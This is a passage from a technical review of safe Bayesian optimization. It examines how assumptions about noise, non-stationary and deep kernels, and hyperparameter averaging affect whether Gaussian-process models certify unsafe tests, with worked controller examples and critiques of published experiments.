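RAHBO's noise band extends to untested inputs because Makarova and colleagues assume that the variance function belongs to a known RKHS, with a known bound on its norm. They also assume a known upper bound on the noise at every input. The user therefore needs to know a kernel and a norm bound for the noise as well as for the function. The example with two halves violates the RKHS assumption for any continuous kernel, because every function in such a kernel's RKHS is continuous and the example's variance jumps from 0.05 to 0.5.

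### Sampling from a known noise distribution

Some noise has no valid $R$ at all, because extreme readings are too common. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann handle such noise by assuming that the user can draw samples from its distribution on a computer. In round $t$, their algorithm draws $m_t$ samples and takes the largest absolute value as a noise bound $\bar\varepsilon_t$. With a single unknown function, $m_t$ must satisfy

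$$(1-\nu)^{m_t} \le \frac{6\kappa}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

Then, with confidence at least $1-\kappa$ over the samples, the chance that the real noise exceeds the bound is at most $\nu$ in every round. For $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, the values in their experiments, the algorithm needs 71 samples in round 1 and 128 in round 20. The resulting scaling factor is

$$\beta_t = B + \sqrt{\frac{s_t}{\lambda}}\,\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\varepsilon_t^2},$$

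where $\lambda$ is the GP's noise variance and $s_t$, the largest eigenvalue of $K_t(K_t + \lambda I)^{-1}$, is always below 1. The norm bound $B$ must still be correct.

This formula allows for all the errors pushing the prediction in the same direction. As measurements are repeated, $\beta_t$ therefore grows as fast as the posterior standard deviation shrinks, so the band can't narrow below roughly $\bar\varepsilon_t$ on each side. For Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.5, about 100 samples typically give a bound near 1.9. The standard formula gave a half-width of 1.20 after ten readings, and more readings would narrow it further.

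Tokmak and colleagues state that all tests are safe with probability at least $1-\nu$, but their noise bound limits the failure probability in each round separately. Over 20 independent rounds, a 90% guarantee per round gives only a 12% guarantee for the whole run. The actual probability is usually much higher, since the largest of 100 samples is typically exceeded only about 1% of the time. To guarantee 90% for the whole run, a user could set $\nu = 0.005$ in each of the 20 rounds. That requires roughly 1,500 to 2,700 samples per round, which takes little computation, but the band becomes wider.

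Tokmak and colleagues ran two synthetic tests and one robot simulation, all with a Matérn-3/2 kernel, a lengthscale of 0.1 and a norm bound of 1. In the first test, the noise was uniform between −0.001 and 0.001, and the method performed about as well as standard safe optimization. However, this test barely depended on the noise, because with $\lambda = 0.01$ the noise adds at most 0.045 to $\beta$ after 20 rounds, while the norm bound adds 1.

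In the second test, the noise was heavy-tailed and grew with the input $a$. It equaled $|a|/5$ times a Student's t variable with ten degrees of freedom. The new method stayed safe, while the standard one tested unsafe inputs. But the standard method was given a noise level of $R = 10^{-5}$, and the noise scale at $a = 0.5$ is 0.1, which is 10,000 times larger. The result shows how dangerous a badly wrong noise level is, but not how the standard method would have performed under heavy-tailed or varying noise with a reasonable $R$.

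The robot test involved tuning two parameters of a controller for a simulated Franka Emika arm. The reward favoured reaching a target quickly with small control inputs, and the safety constraint required the distance to the target to shrink sufficiently. Starting from one safe setting, the algorithm ran 200 experiments without a safety violation and found a better controller. The method assumed constant Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.0001, so the test provides no evidence about noise that varies or has heavy tails.

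The scenario method needs the most complete knowledge of the noise, because the user must be able to sample from its distribution at every input the algorithm may test. A physical model of a radar sensor or a network delay might provide that distribution. Recorded errors from earlier tests would not be enough if the noise varies with the input. For example, 71 samples from the quiet half would typically give a bound of about 0.58, which Gaussian noise in the other half would exceed 41% of the time instead of the permitted 10%.

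## Functions whose behaviour changes across the domain, and learned kernels

Like the noise, the function can behave differently in different parts of the domain. A controller's performance may hardly change over a wide range of settings and then fall off sharply where the controller becomes unstable. The squared-exponential and Matérn kernels assume the same typical rate of variation everywhere, so a model fitted where performance changes slowly predicts slow change elsewhere too. More flexible kernels can represent such a drop, but either the user has to know roughly where it is, or the model has to learn it from measurements that a safe run avoids.

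### What a stationary kernel assumes

A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the separation between two inputs:

$$k(x, x') = k(x - x').$$

Under a stationary kernel, the correlation between the function values at two inputs doesn't change when both inputs move by the same amount. The model therefore uses one lengthscale and one signal variance for the whole domain, and applies the variability estimated from data near the safe seed everywhere else.

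Noack, Luo and Risser (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Non-Stationary Kernels for Deeper Gaussian Processes*, point out that real data are almost never exactly stationary. They took 40 evenly spaced measurements of a function that oscillates near both ends and is almost straight in the middle. A stationary and a non-stationary kernel gave similar predictions, but the stationary model was needlessly uncertain in the middle. This error was cautious because the data included the oscillating parts. A safe run usually starts in a calm part of the domain and has no data from the more variable parts, so its model may be too confident about them.

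### A controller close to instability

Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2017), in *On the Design of LQR Kernels for Efficient Controller Learning*, studied a system simple enough to have an exact formula. Its state follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t + v_t$, where $v_t$ is a random disturbance with variance 1, and the controller applies $u_t = f x_t$. The engineer tunes the gain $f$. The long-run average cost is

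$$J(f) = \frac{q + r f^2}{1 - (0.9 + f)^2} \qquad \text{for } -1.9 < f < 0.1,$$

where $q$ and $r$ are the weights on the state and on the control effort. At either end of the range the system becomes unstable and the cost grows without limit. With $q = r = 1$, the cost is 1.49 at a gain of −0.5 and 1.70 at −0.3, but 5.3 at 0 and 10.3 at 0.05.

Suppose any cost above 5 is unsafe, so the safety margin $5 - J(f)$ must not fall below 0. The engineer measures this margin at gains of −0.7, −0.5 and −0.3, and the readings happen to equal the true values of 3.45, 3.51 and 3.30. The model has a squared-exponential kernel with $\sigma_f = 5$, $\sigma_n = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$. The table shows the model's predictions for two untested gains, each 0.55 from the middle measurement.

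| Lengthscale | Gain | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.05 | 2.92 | 0.64 | 1.65 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 1.29 | −5.28 |
| 0.4 | −1.05 | 2.39 | 2.42 | −2.45 | 2.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.19 | 2.42 | −2.65 | −5.28 |

A lengthscale of 1 suits the left side very well, but on the right the model certifies a gain whose cost is twice the limit, and another, 0.1, at which the system is no longer stable. With a lengthscale of 0.4, the model avoids both mistakes but fails to certify the gain of −1.05, which is safe by a wide margin. This lengthscale is still too long for the drop, since the true margin at a gain of 0.05 is 3.1 standard deviations below the prediction. Marco and colleagues used the same signal variance and a lengthscale of 0.4 for this system. After four measurements, they also found that the model fitted poorly,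 partly because the cost is steep in one place and flat in another.

The drop doesn't show up in the standard deviation. For each lengthscale, the standard deviation is the same at both gains, because they are equally far from the data and the variance formula contains no measured values. Re-estimating the lengthscale from these three readings wouldn't help, since their likelihood is about ten times as high with a lengthscale of 1 as with 0.4.

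Sometimes the drop is a jump, because an unstable test has to be stopped and returns no reading. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) built a GP model that learns from such failures as well as from ordinary readings, designed for robots on which a failure is undesirable but not catastrophic. Stenger and colleagues describe a simpler approach that records a fixed penalty for each crash, but choosing a penalty that keeps the function smooth at the border can take considerable expertise. Both approaches need crashes to learn from, but safe optimization rules out crashes.

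### Letting the lengthscale vary

The Gibbs kernel replaces the single lengthscale with a function $\ell(x)$. For one input, it is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(x)\,\ell(x')}{\ell(x)^2 + \ell(x')^2}}\; \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell(x)^2 + \ell(x')^2}\right).$$

If $\ell$ is constant, this is the squared-exponential kernel. The square-root factor lowers the correlation between inputs with different lengthscales and keeps the kernel valid for any positive function $\ell(x)$.

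In the controller example, suppose the engineer sets the lengthscale to 1 for gains below −0.1 and to 0.1 above. The predictions below −0.1 don't change, so the model still certifies −1.05. At 0.05 it now predicts a margin of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 4.4. It doesn't certify this gain, and its band includes the true value. But if the engineer places the change at 0.1 instead of −0.1, the model certifies 0.05 exactly as before. The engineer can't tell from the three readings which position is right, since they all come from the region where the lengthscale is 1.

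Input warping keeps a stationary kernel $k_s$ but stretches the input axis first:

$$k(x,x') = k_s\left(w(x) - w(x')\right).$$

Where the warping function $w$ is steep, nearby inputs end up far apart and their correlation falls. The local lengthscale is roughly $\ell/|w'(x)|$. *Convergence rates of non-stationary and deep Gaussian process regression* (2023) gives the example $w(x) = (x+1.5)^4$, which maps −0.75 and −0.5 to points 0.68 apart, and 0.5 and 0.75 to points 9.6 apart. *Input Warping for Bayesian Optimization of Non-stationary Functions* (2014) applied warping to ordinary Bayesian optimization. Statisticians had proposed the idea more than two decades earlier, but according to Noack and colleagues it went largely unused because there were no reliable ways to fit the warping.

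A third option is to split the domain into regions and give each its own kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_j s_j(x)\,s_j(x')\,k_j(x,x'),$$

where $s_j(x)$ is 1 inside region $j$ and 0 outside. The values in different regions are then uncorrelated. This prevents readings in the calm region from certifying anything beyond the border, but it also stops the safe set at the border unless the prior alone certifies inputs on the other side. A safe algorithm would otherwise need a separate seed in each region. Smooth functions $s_j$ that overlap would let some information across, and then the user has to decide how much.

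All three methods add hyperparameters that must be estimated from the data. Noack and colleagues report that most of the early non-stationary methods had about as many hyperparameters as data points. In a safe run, the extra hyperparameters that matter most describe the region without data, so their values come from the user's prior or the software's starting point.

### Using a model of the machine

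Physical knowledge can supply what the data lack. Marco and colleagues built a kernel from the cost formula itself. If $\phi(f)$ is the cost under an approximate linear model of the system, the kernel is

$$k(f,f') = \sigma^2\,\phi(f)\,\phi(f').$$

Every function this GP can produce is a multiple of $\phi$, so each one has the steep rise near instability. With the correct linear model, four measurements gave an almost perfect fit. The fit was worse when the model's coefficients were off by about 10%.

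Such an error is dangerous in a safe run because this kernel leaves almost no uncertainty. One exact reading determines the multiple and reduces the standard deviation to zero at every gain. Suppose the true coefficient of $x_t$ is 1.0 and the model assumes 0.9. After an exact reading at −0.5, the model predicts a cost of 4.6 at a gain of −0.03 and certifies that gain with no uncertainty, although the true cost there is 16.9.

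In the same paper, Marco and colleagues proposed a more flexible kernel that combines the cost functions of several plausible linear models. They considered only gains that would be stable under every model within a stated range, a restriction they recommend for safety-critical systems. The kernels improved ordinary optimization in simulations, but the simulations did not test how often a safe algorithm would violate a constraint.

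### Deep kernels

Deep kernel learning uses a neural network $g_\phi$ to learn the warping. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and a standard kernel compares the features:

$$k(x,x') = k_s\left(g_\phi(x),\, g_\phi(x')\right).$$

The usual method fits the network's weights $\phi$ together with the ordinary hyperparameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood.

With enough data, the network in a deep kernel can find structure that a standard kernel misses. In *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) modelled an oscillating system with two state variables. They first trained the network on 1,000 samples, then used 100 samples for the predictions. The deep kernel captured the oscillation, while a squared-exponential kernel correlated only nearby points. The deep kernel's predictions were also more accurate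 and less uncertain.

A safe run does not have those 1,000 samples and may end after 20 or 30 measurements. The network in a one-dimensional experiment discussed below has about 5,350 adjustable weights, while a squared-exponential model has three hyperparameters.

### How a deep kernel becomes overconfident

Among models that fit the data, the marginal likelihood is higher for those in which the measured values are strongly correlated. A network can produce this correlation by giving different inputs nearly identical features, which researchers call feature collapse. The GP then treats these inputs as if they were the same, so a measurement at one removes nearly all the uncertainty about the others.

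The controller example shows how collapse can raise the likelihood. If the network gives every gain the same features, the model treats the safety margin as constant and the differences among the three readings as noise. This model has almost seven times the likelihood of the squared-exponential model with a lengthscale of 1. It predicts a margin of 3.42 with a standard deviation of 0.06 at every gain, including the unstable ones.

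A stationary kernel with an extremely long lengthscale would make the same prediction, but a single reading from the steep part of the function would force a shorter lengthscale everywhere. A network can instead separate the inputs whose readings differ and leave the rest collapsed together. A good fit to the measured data is therefore no evidence that the network separates untested inputs from tested ones.

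Collapse also makes a confidence theorem inapplicable if the true function differs between two inputs with identical features. Every function in a deep kernel's RKHS has equal values at such inputs, so the true function lies outside the RKHS and no norm bound $B$ is valid. Unlike the problem of a wrong lengthscale, this one remains even on a finite grid.

### Experiments on overfitting

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, fitted a deep kernel to 200 points from a one-dimensional data set. The fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly, and the correlation between all inputs was close to 1. A squared-exponential GP fitted the data well, and an ordinary neural network of the same design overfitted less than the deep kernel. Training the deep kernel from different starting weights also produced different curves.

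They then compared the methods on five standard regression data sets. When each training step used all the data, deep kernels overfitted badly, in most cases worse than plain networks. On data about the energy use of buildings, the log marginal likelihood per data point was 3.01 for the deep kernel and −0.07 for an ordinary GP, so choosing a model by marginal likelihood would have meant picking the one that overfitted. Training deep kernels on small random batches generally gave better predictions, although it lowered the log marginal likelihood on the energy data to 1.21 per data point.

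Ober and colleagues found the same conflict when predicting people's ages from photographs of their faces, using a dataset of 23,708 images. They started from a trained network and fitted the whole deep kernel with batches of either 100 or 200 images. The larger batches raised the training objective, a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, from 1.03 to 1.43 per image, but the average log likelihood on new images fell from −4.7 to −10.4, which means the model was often confidently wrong.

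### A dispute about the cause

Ober and colleagues explain the overfitting with a short calculation. If the kernel is $\sigma_f^2 \hat k$ and $A$ is the matrix of $\hat k$ values plus the rescaled noise, the best signal variance for $N$ measurements is $\hat\sigma_f^2 = y^\top A^{-1} y / N$. Substituting it into the log marginal likelihood gives, apart from a constant,

$$-\frac{N}{2} \;-\; \frac{N}{2}\log\left(\frac{y^\top A^{-1} y}{N}\right) \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\log\det A.$$

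The original data-fit term has become $-N/2$ for any kernel. They conclude that training improves the likelihood mainly by shrinking the determinant, which means correlating as many points as possible.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues dispute this in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025). Wilson and Hu introduced deep kernel learning with two co-authors in 2016. The response points out that the middle term still depends on how well the kernel fits the data, so fit and complexity remain in balance. It argues that if the determinant dominated, ordinary GPs would also learn enormous lengthscales and produce nearly straight lines, which they don't do in practice.

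The algebra supports their objection, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the overfitting. The reply contains no new experiments and accepts that results are sensitive to how the user trains the model. A flexible network can also improve both terms at once by giving similar features to inputs with similar readings. The example of ordinary GPs is less reassuring for safe exploration, where a few nearly equal readings produce enormous lengthscales.

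Wilson and colleagues recommend several precautions, including training the network beforehand and then freezing it, and maximizing a conditional marginal likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts some of the data after seeing the rest. They report that the conditional likelihood helped deep kernels most on small data sets. But it can only score predictions at measured inputs, so in a safe run it would not test the model's predictions beyond the safe set.

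### Fully Bayesian training and distance-preserving networks

A fully Bayesian treatment keeps many plausible sets of weights instead of the single best one. On the one-dimensional data, Ober and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples these sets in proportion to their posterior probability. The overfitting disappeared, even with a smaller sample of the data, and the uncertainty outside the data was larger than the squared-exponential GP's. The method was too slow for the photographs, but a faster approximation gave new images an average log likelihood of 0.42, compared with −6.9 for a deep kernel trained from scratch in the usual way.

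The other remedy restricts the network so that it can't collapse its features. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, aim for a network that approximately preserves distances:

$$c_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|g_\phi(x) - g_\phi(x')\| \;\le\; c_2\,\|x - x'\|, \qquad c_1 > 0.$$

The lower limit keeps distinct inputs apart, and the upper limit prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Both limits come from building the network out of blocks that add a correction to their input, and limiting how fast each correction can change.

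They tested whether the model's uncertainty could distinguish the kinds of images it had trained on from photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One deep kernel method scored 0.498 with an unrestricted network and 0.959 with a distance-preserving one. A second method's score rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The networks also had different architectures, so the distance-preserving restriction may not account for the whole improvement.

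Preserving distances doesn't ensure the right lengthscale. If each correction can change at most half as fast as its input, a network of three blocks can still shrink distances to one eighth of their original size. The lengthscale measured in the original input could then be eight times the one in the base kernel. Even a network that preserved distances perfectly would leave the base kernel stationary, and the problem of the sharp drop would return.

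*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still uses this restriction for models with many outputs, on the grounds that unrestricted deep kernels are overconfident on new data.

### Missing safety guarantees

As of late 2026, no safe optimization method appears to have a guarantee that covers a non-stationary or deep kernel learned during the run. Stationary kernels remain the norm in practice. Stenger and colleagues found little work on controller tuning with models that learn correlations between inputs, such as Bayesian neural networks. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) explicitly assumes stationary kernels for its safety functions, and Castell Blasco and Bouton say they chose the squared exponential kernel partly because it is common in the field.

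Two results come close to such a guarantee. Reed and colleagues use deep kernels to construct controllers with what they call correctness guarantees, and tested the method on systems with up to five state variables. Their proof accounts for the model's posterior uncertainty, but it assumes that the true dynamics are a sample from the GP with the learned kernel. They warn that a poorly trained network may underestimate uncertainty. Their method also starts from independent samples of the system, so it doesn't address how to collect the data safely.

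Oliveira (2026), in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, proves confidence bounds for neural networks and similar models trained on data that an algorithm chose for itself. The proof bounds the network's complicated kernel by a multiple of a Matérn kernel, which allows uncertainty formulas like those for GPs. The main theorem shows that an optimizer's average loss of reward per round tends to zero on a finite set of inputs if the network can represent the true function exactly. The theorem doesn't cover safety constraints.

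Existing theory covers non-stationary kernels that the user fixes in advance, because Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem doesn't require stationarity. It applies to a Gibbs kernel with a chosen $\ell(x)$, or to a deep kernel trained in a simulator and frozen before the first real test. The true function must belong to that kernel's RKHS, with a norm below a known $B$. If the simulator places the onset of instability at a gain of 0.1 when it is really at 0, this assumption can be false without any sign in the first safe measurements.

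## Averaging over hyperparameters instead of picking one

Estimating a single lengthscale discards others that fit the data almost as well. The fully Bayesian alternative keeps them, weights each by its probability given the data, and averages their predictions. This usually widens the uncertainty band when measurements are few, which is when a single estimate is most likely to be overconfident. But early in a safe run the weights come mostly from the user's prior, and a lengthscale that implies danger barely affects the result if its weight is small.

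### A mixture of Gaussian processes

The user first chooses a hyperprior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the hyperparameters. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the marginal likelihood to give the posterior over hyperparameters:

$$p(\theta \mid y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Lalchand and Rasmussen (2019), in *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression*, set out how to predict with it. Each draw $\theta_j$ from this posterior gives an ordinary GP with mean $\mu_j(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$. The prediction is a mixture, the average of these Gaussian distributions. For $M$ draws, its mean and variance are

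$$\bar\mu(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mu_j(x), \qquad \bar\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \sigma_j^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\mu_j(x) - \bar\mu(x)\right)^2.$$

The last term is the disagreement between the models, which a single estimate leaves out.

A mixture isn't Gaussian, so two standard deviations below the mean no longer corresponds to a probability of 2.3%. Lalchand and Rasmussen find its quantiles by simulation. A safety decision doesn't need the simulation, because the probability of a value below the threshold $h$ is the average of the individual models' probabilities:

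$$P\left(f(x) < h \mid y_t\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \Phi\left(\frac{h - \mu_j(x)}{\sigma_j(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

### One reading and two lengthscales

In the earlier example with one exact reading of 1, a model with lengthscale 4 certified every input up to 1.89, although the true lengthscale was 1. Suppose the engineer gives a weight of 0.9 to lengthscale 4 and 0.1 to lengthscale 1. At 1.89, the probability of a value below the threshold is 2.3% under lengthscale 4 and 43% under lengthscale 1, so the mixture gives 6.4%. An engineer who tolerates at most 2.3% would reject this input. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the mixture gives 2.7%, only slightly more than the 2.3% under lengthscale 4 alone.

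The reading can't change these weights, because it is equally probable under both lengthscales. The hyperprior therefore makes the safety decision.

Additional readings near the seed tend to favour the long lengthscale. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, two readings of 1 taken 0.5 apart are 2.7 times as probable under lengthscale 4 as under lengthscale 1, which lowers the weight of lengthscale 1 from 0.1 to 0.04.

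Averaging could still have prevented the unsafe test in the cosine example. The estimated lengthscale there reached its bound of 4, and the model certified inputs up to 1.94, past the last safe input at 1.57. If the engineer had given lengthscales 1 and 4 equal prior weight, a mixture with a 2.3% limit would have certified inputs only up to 0.77. With a prior weight of 1% on lengthscale 1, it would have certified inputs up to 1.90, and the unsafe test would have gone ahead.

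### Three safe sets from the same mixture

An engineer can use several rules to turn a mixture into a safe set. The table applies three of them to the one-reading example. The last column gives the probability that the edge of the safe set is unsafe when the true lengthscale is 1.

| Rule for certifying an input | Certified distance, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Certified distance, weights 0.99 and 0.01 | Edge unsafe (weights 0.9 and 0.1) |
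|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture mean minus two standard deviations is above the threshold | 1.32 | 1.82 | 32% |
| Mixture probability of a violation is at most 2.3% | 1.01 | 1.82 | 23% |
| Lower bound is above the threshold under both lengthscales | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.3% |

The first two rules differ because the short lengthscale gives the mixture a long lower tail, which a Gaussian with the same mean and variance lacks. At a distance of 1.2, the probability of a violation is 1.5% under that Gaussian and 2.9% under the mixture.

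Some methods replace the mixture with a single Gaussian to save computation. *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer, 2022) looks for the measurements that best improve a model of a machine while avoiding unsafe ones. It averages over hyperparameters, but chooses the next measurement using a Gaussian matched to the mixture. Its formula for the safety probability also uses a single Gaussian.

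Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, average the probability of satisfying the constraints over the hyperparameters. They require this probability to be high only for the final answer. During the search, a low probability makes a test less attractive but doesn't rule it out, so a safe optimizer would have to apply their requirement before every test.

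The second rule constrains low-weight models only weakly. If the mixture's violation probability is at most $\delta$, a model with weight $w$ can have a violation probability of up to $\delta/w$. With $\delta = 2.3\%$ and $w = 0.1$, this is the 23% in the table. A model with a weight below 2.3% imposes no limit, so the rule can certify an input that is certain to be unsafe under that model. A stricter $\delta$ brings the rule closer to the worst case. With $\delta = 0.25\%$, the certified distance for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 falls to 0.48.

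The third rule doesn't depend on the weights, but the engineer has to decide which lengthscales to include. If the rule covered only the most probable 95%, it would drop a lengthscale with a weight of 1%, and the certified distance would jump from 0.47 to 1.89.

### Computing the posterior over hyperparameters

With two candidate lengthscales the weights are easy to calculate, but with a continuous range the posterior has no simple formula. The usual method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the hyperparameters as the position of a moving particle, gives it random pushes, and uses the gradient of the posterior to simulate its path. Over many pushes, the particle stops in each region in proportion to that region's probability.

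Every step of the path requires inverting the kernel matrix, and the computing time for that grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?*, De Ath, Everson and Fieldsend (2021) kept every 50th draw until they had 256, so they needed at least 12,800 draws for each new measurement. This is a burden when measurements are quick and numerous. A safe run may have only 30 measurements, each taking a flight or a day, so the computing time should rarely matter.

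Simpson, Lalchand and Rasmussen (2020), in *Marginalised Gaussian Processes with Nested Sampling*, use nested sampling, which copes better with posteriors that have several separate peaks. It starts with 100 draws from the hyperprior, then repeatedly replaces the draw with the lowest likelihood with a new one that has a higher likelihood. Each replacement shrinks the remaining part of the hyperprior by about 1%. The removed draws, weighted by their likelihood and by the share of the hyperprior they represent, approximate the posterior. In their time-series tests, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took about twice as long as nested sampling.

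Variational inference is faster because it fits a Gaussian to the posterior, usually on a logarithmic scale. Lalchand and Rasmussen found its predictions nearly as accurate as those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but its uncertainty intervals were narrower, which is the wrong direction to err for safety. De Ath and colleagues found that it usually did worse in their optimization tests than using the most probable hyperparameters, and they suspect that a Gaussian can't match the boomerang-like shape the posterior often has.

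### Choosing the hyperprior

Hyperpriors from ordinary optimization can give very little weight to the lengthscales that matter for safety. De Ath and colleagues scale every input to run from 0 to 1 and, following the recommendations of a popular software library, use a gamma distribution with mean 0.5 for the lengthscale, which gives lengthscales of 1/14 or less a probability of only about 1%. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a lengthscale of 1/14 of the search range for their quadrotor. If that choice was right, the first tests under this hyperprior would have gone ahead almost as if such short lengthscales were impossible.

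A vague hyperprior isn't necessarily cautious either. *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning* (Hvarfner, Hutter and colleagues, 2023) uses a very broad lognormal distribution over lengthscales, with a median of 1. For inputs that run from 0 to 1, it puts half its probability on lengthscales longer than the whole domain and about 6% on lengthscales of 1/14 or less.

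Hvarfner and colleagues also show that the choice of hyperprior still matters when averaging over hyperparameters. They optimized eight-input functions drawn from a GP, so they knew the true hyperparameters. Two common hyperpriors, both with full averaging, led to clearly different results, and using the true hyperparameters worked far better than either.

Lalchand and Rasmussen faced the same difficulty with a series of 144 airline passenger counts, which barely determined several hyperparameters. They centred the hyperpriors for these on the maximum likelihood estimates. That may be reasonable for forecasting, but in a safe run a lengthscale estimate that is too long would become the centre of the prior that is supposed to correct it.

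A cautious user could instead start from the shortest lengthscale worth guarding against and work out how much hyperprior weight it needs. With $\delta = 2.3\%$, keeping the violation probability under that lengthscale at 5% or less requires a weight of about 0.46. Few people would say that such a hyperprior describes their beliefs, so lowering $\delta$ is probably the more natural fix.

### Evidence on predictions

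Neal observed in *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification* that averaging over hyperparameters often gives similar results to using a point estimate, but may be more robust for elaborate models. Later experimental results are mostly consistent with this.

Lalchand and Rasmussen compared averaging over hyperparameters with choosing them by maximum likelihood on four data sets. Averaging with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reduced the typical prediction error from 4.23 to 2.37 on carbon dioxide measurements, from 21.1 to 16.5 on airline data, and from 6.1 to 5.5 on concrete strength. It made no difference for wine quality, where the relationship is nearly linear. On the carbon dioxide data, which required predictions far beyond the last measurement, the intervals from averaging contained the true values, while maximum likelihood underestimated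 the uncertainty.

Simpson and colleagues found a similar effect with a flexible kernel that had 22 hyperparameters. On a series of birth counts, nominal 95% intervals contained 84% of the test values with maximum likelihood, 93% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 99% with nested sampling. Over 13 time series, the average negative log density of the test values, where lower is better, was 18.7 for maximum likelihood, 6.3 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 6.0 for nested sampling. Most of this gain came from one series, on wages. Without it, the averages would be 7.0, 6.1 and 5.9. So averaging over hyperparameters brought a modest improvement in most cases and prevented one very poor result, which is what a safety engineer would want from it.

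In simulations with ten measurements, maximum likelihood severely underestimated the noise, and both averaging methods did much better. But these measurements came from the whole domain, unlike those at the start of a safe run.

### Evidence from optimization

Bayesian optimization usually ranks candidate inputs by a score averaged over hyperparameters. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams popularized this approach in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) and called it critical to robust results. In 100 runs on a standard test function with two inputs, it beat using a point estimate of the hyperparameters.

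De Ath and colleagues tested averaging over hyperparameters on 15 functions at four noise levels, with 51 runs each. Averaging helped expected improvement when every input had its own lengthscale, most clearly without noise. It did not help consistently with one shared lengthscale, probably because the data soon determined the few hyperparameters. For an optimizer that ranks inputs by the upper end of the band, averaging almost always worsened the search, because the wider band caused too much exploration. None of these tests had safety constraints. In a safe optimizer, a wider band would also restrict which inputs the algorithm may test, so averaging might reduce violations but slow progress.

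Hvarfner and colleagues go further and measure where the sampled models' predictions differ most, because those readings give the most information about the hyperparameters. A safe algorithm could do this within the inputs that every plausible model certifies as safe. In the one-reading example, an input at 0.47 is acceptable under both lengthscales. An exact reading of 0.7 there would be about five times as probable under lengthscale 1 as under lengthscale 4, and would raise the weight of lengthscale 1 from 0.1 to 0.37. A reading of 0.99 would be about four times as probable under lengthscale 4 as under lengthscale 1.

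### What averaging can and cannot promise

The argument for averaging doesn't depend on having a lot of data. If the function is a draw from a GP whose hyperparameters came from the hyperprior, each test that satisfies the 2.3% rule has at most a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, whether it comes after one measurement or a hundred.

*Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* applies a similar limit but warns that the tested points may be unsafe more often because an algorithm selects them.

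The concern in this 2024 paper is justified when the prior is wrong. With a correct prior, selection does no harm, because the posterior already accounts for the data that led to the choice. The limit applies to each test separately, though, so over 20 tests the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 46%.

An engineer with one machine has one fixed function, and averaging over the hyperprior guarantees nothing about it. Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* that averaging methods typically lack guarantees even for ordinary optimization.

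Averaging also can't add functions that none of the models allows. A mixture of squared-exponential kernels with different lengthscales still assumes that the function is infinitely smooth, so it rules out kinks. On one test function whose behaviour varied across the domain, Hvarfner and colleagues found that the hyperparameters kept growing as data accumulated, and their method did worse than its competitors.

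In the earlier controller example, averaging hides a danger that is visible under one of the models. Three readings from the flat part of the cost curve were about ten times as probable under a lengthscale of 1 as under 0.4. If both lengthscales start with equal weight, the shorter one ends with a weight of about 0.09. At a gain of 0.05, the probability of a violation is 18% under the shorter lengthscale and practically zero under the longer one. The mixture therefore gives 1.7%, which is low enough to certify the gain, even though its true cost is twice the limit. The rule based on the mixture's mean and standard deviation also certifies it, while the rule that requires the gain to pass under both models rejects it.

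In *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024) designed an optimizer for functions that may be less smooth in unmeasured regions. It considers several lengthscales and gradually adds shorter ones. In their tests, it outperformed both maximum likelihood and averaging over hyperparameters.

The posterior over hyperparameters can be useful without averaging. Margraf and colleagues suggest drawing a finite set of candidate models from it. During the search, they choose tests using the most optimistic candidate, which a safe algorithm could not do. At the end, they recommend the tested design with the lowest predicted risk under the worst candidate that the data have not ruled out. *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses the posterior to build bounds that cover most of the plausible lengthscales. Capone and colleagues do the same,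 and their bounds outperformed fully Bayesian GPs in their own benchmark.

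## Bounds that hold over a range of hyperparameters or kernels

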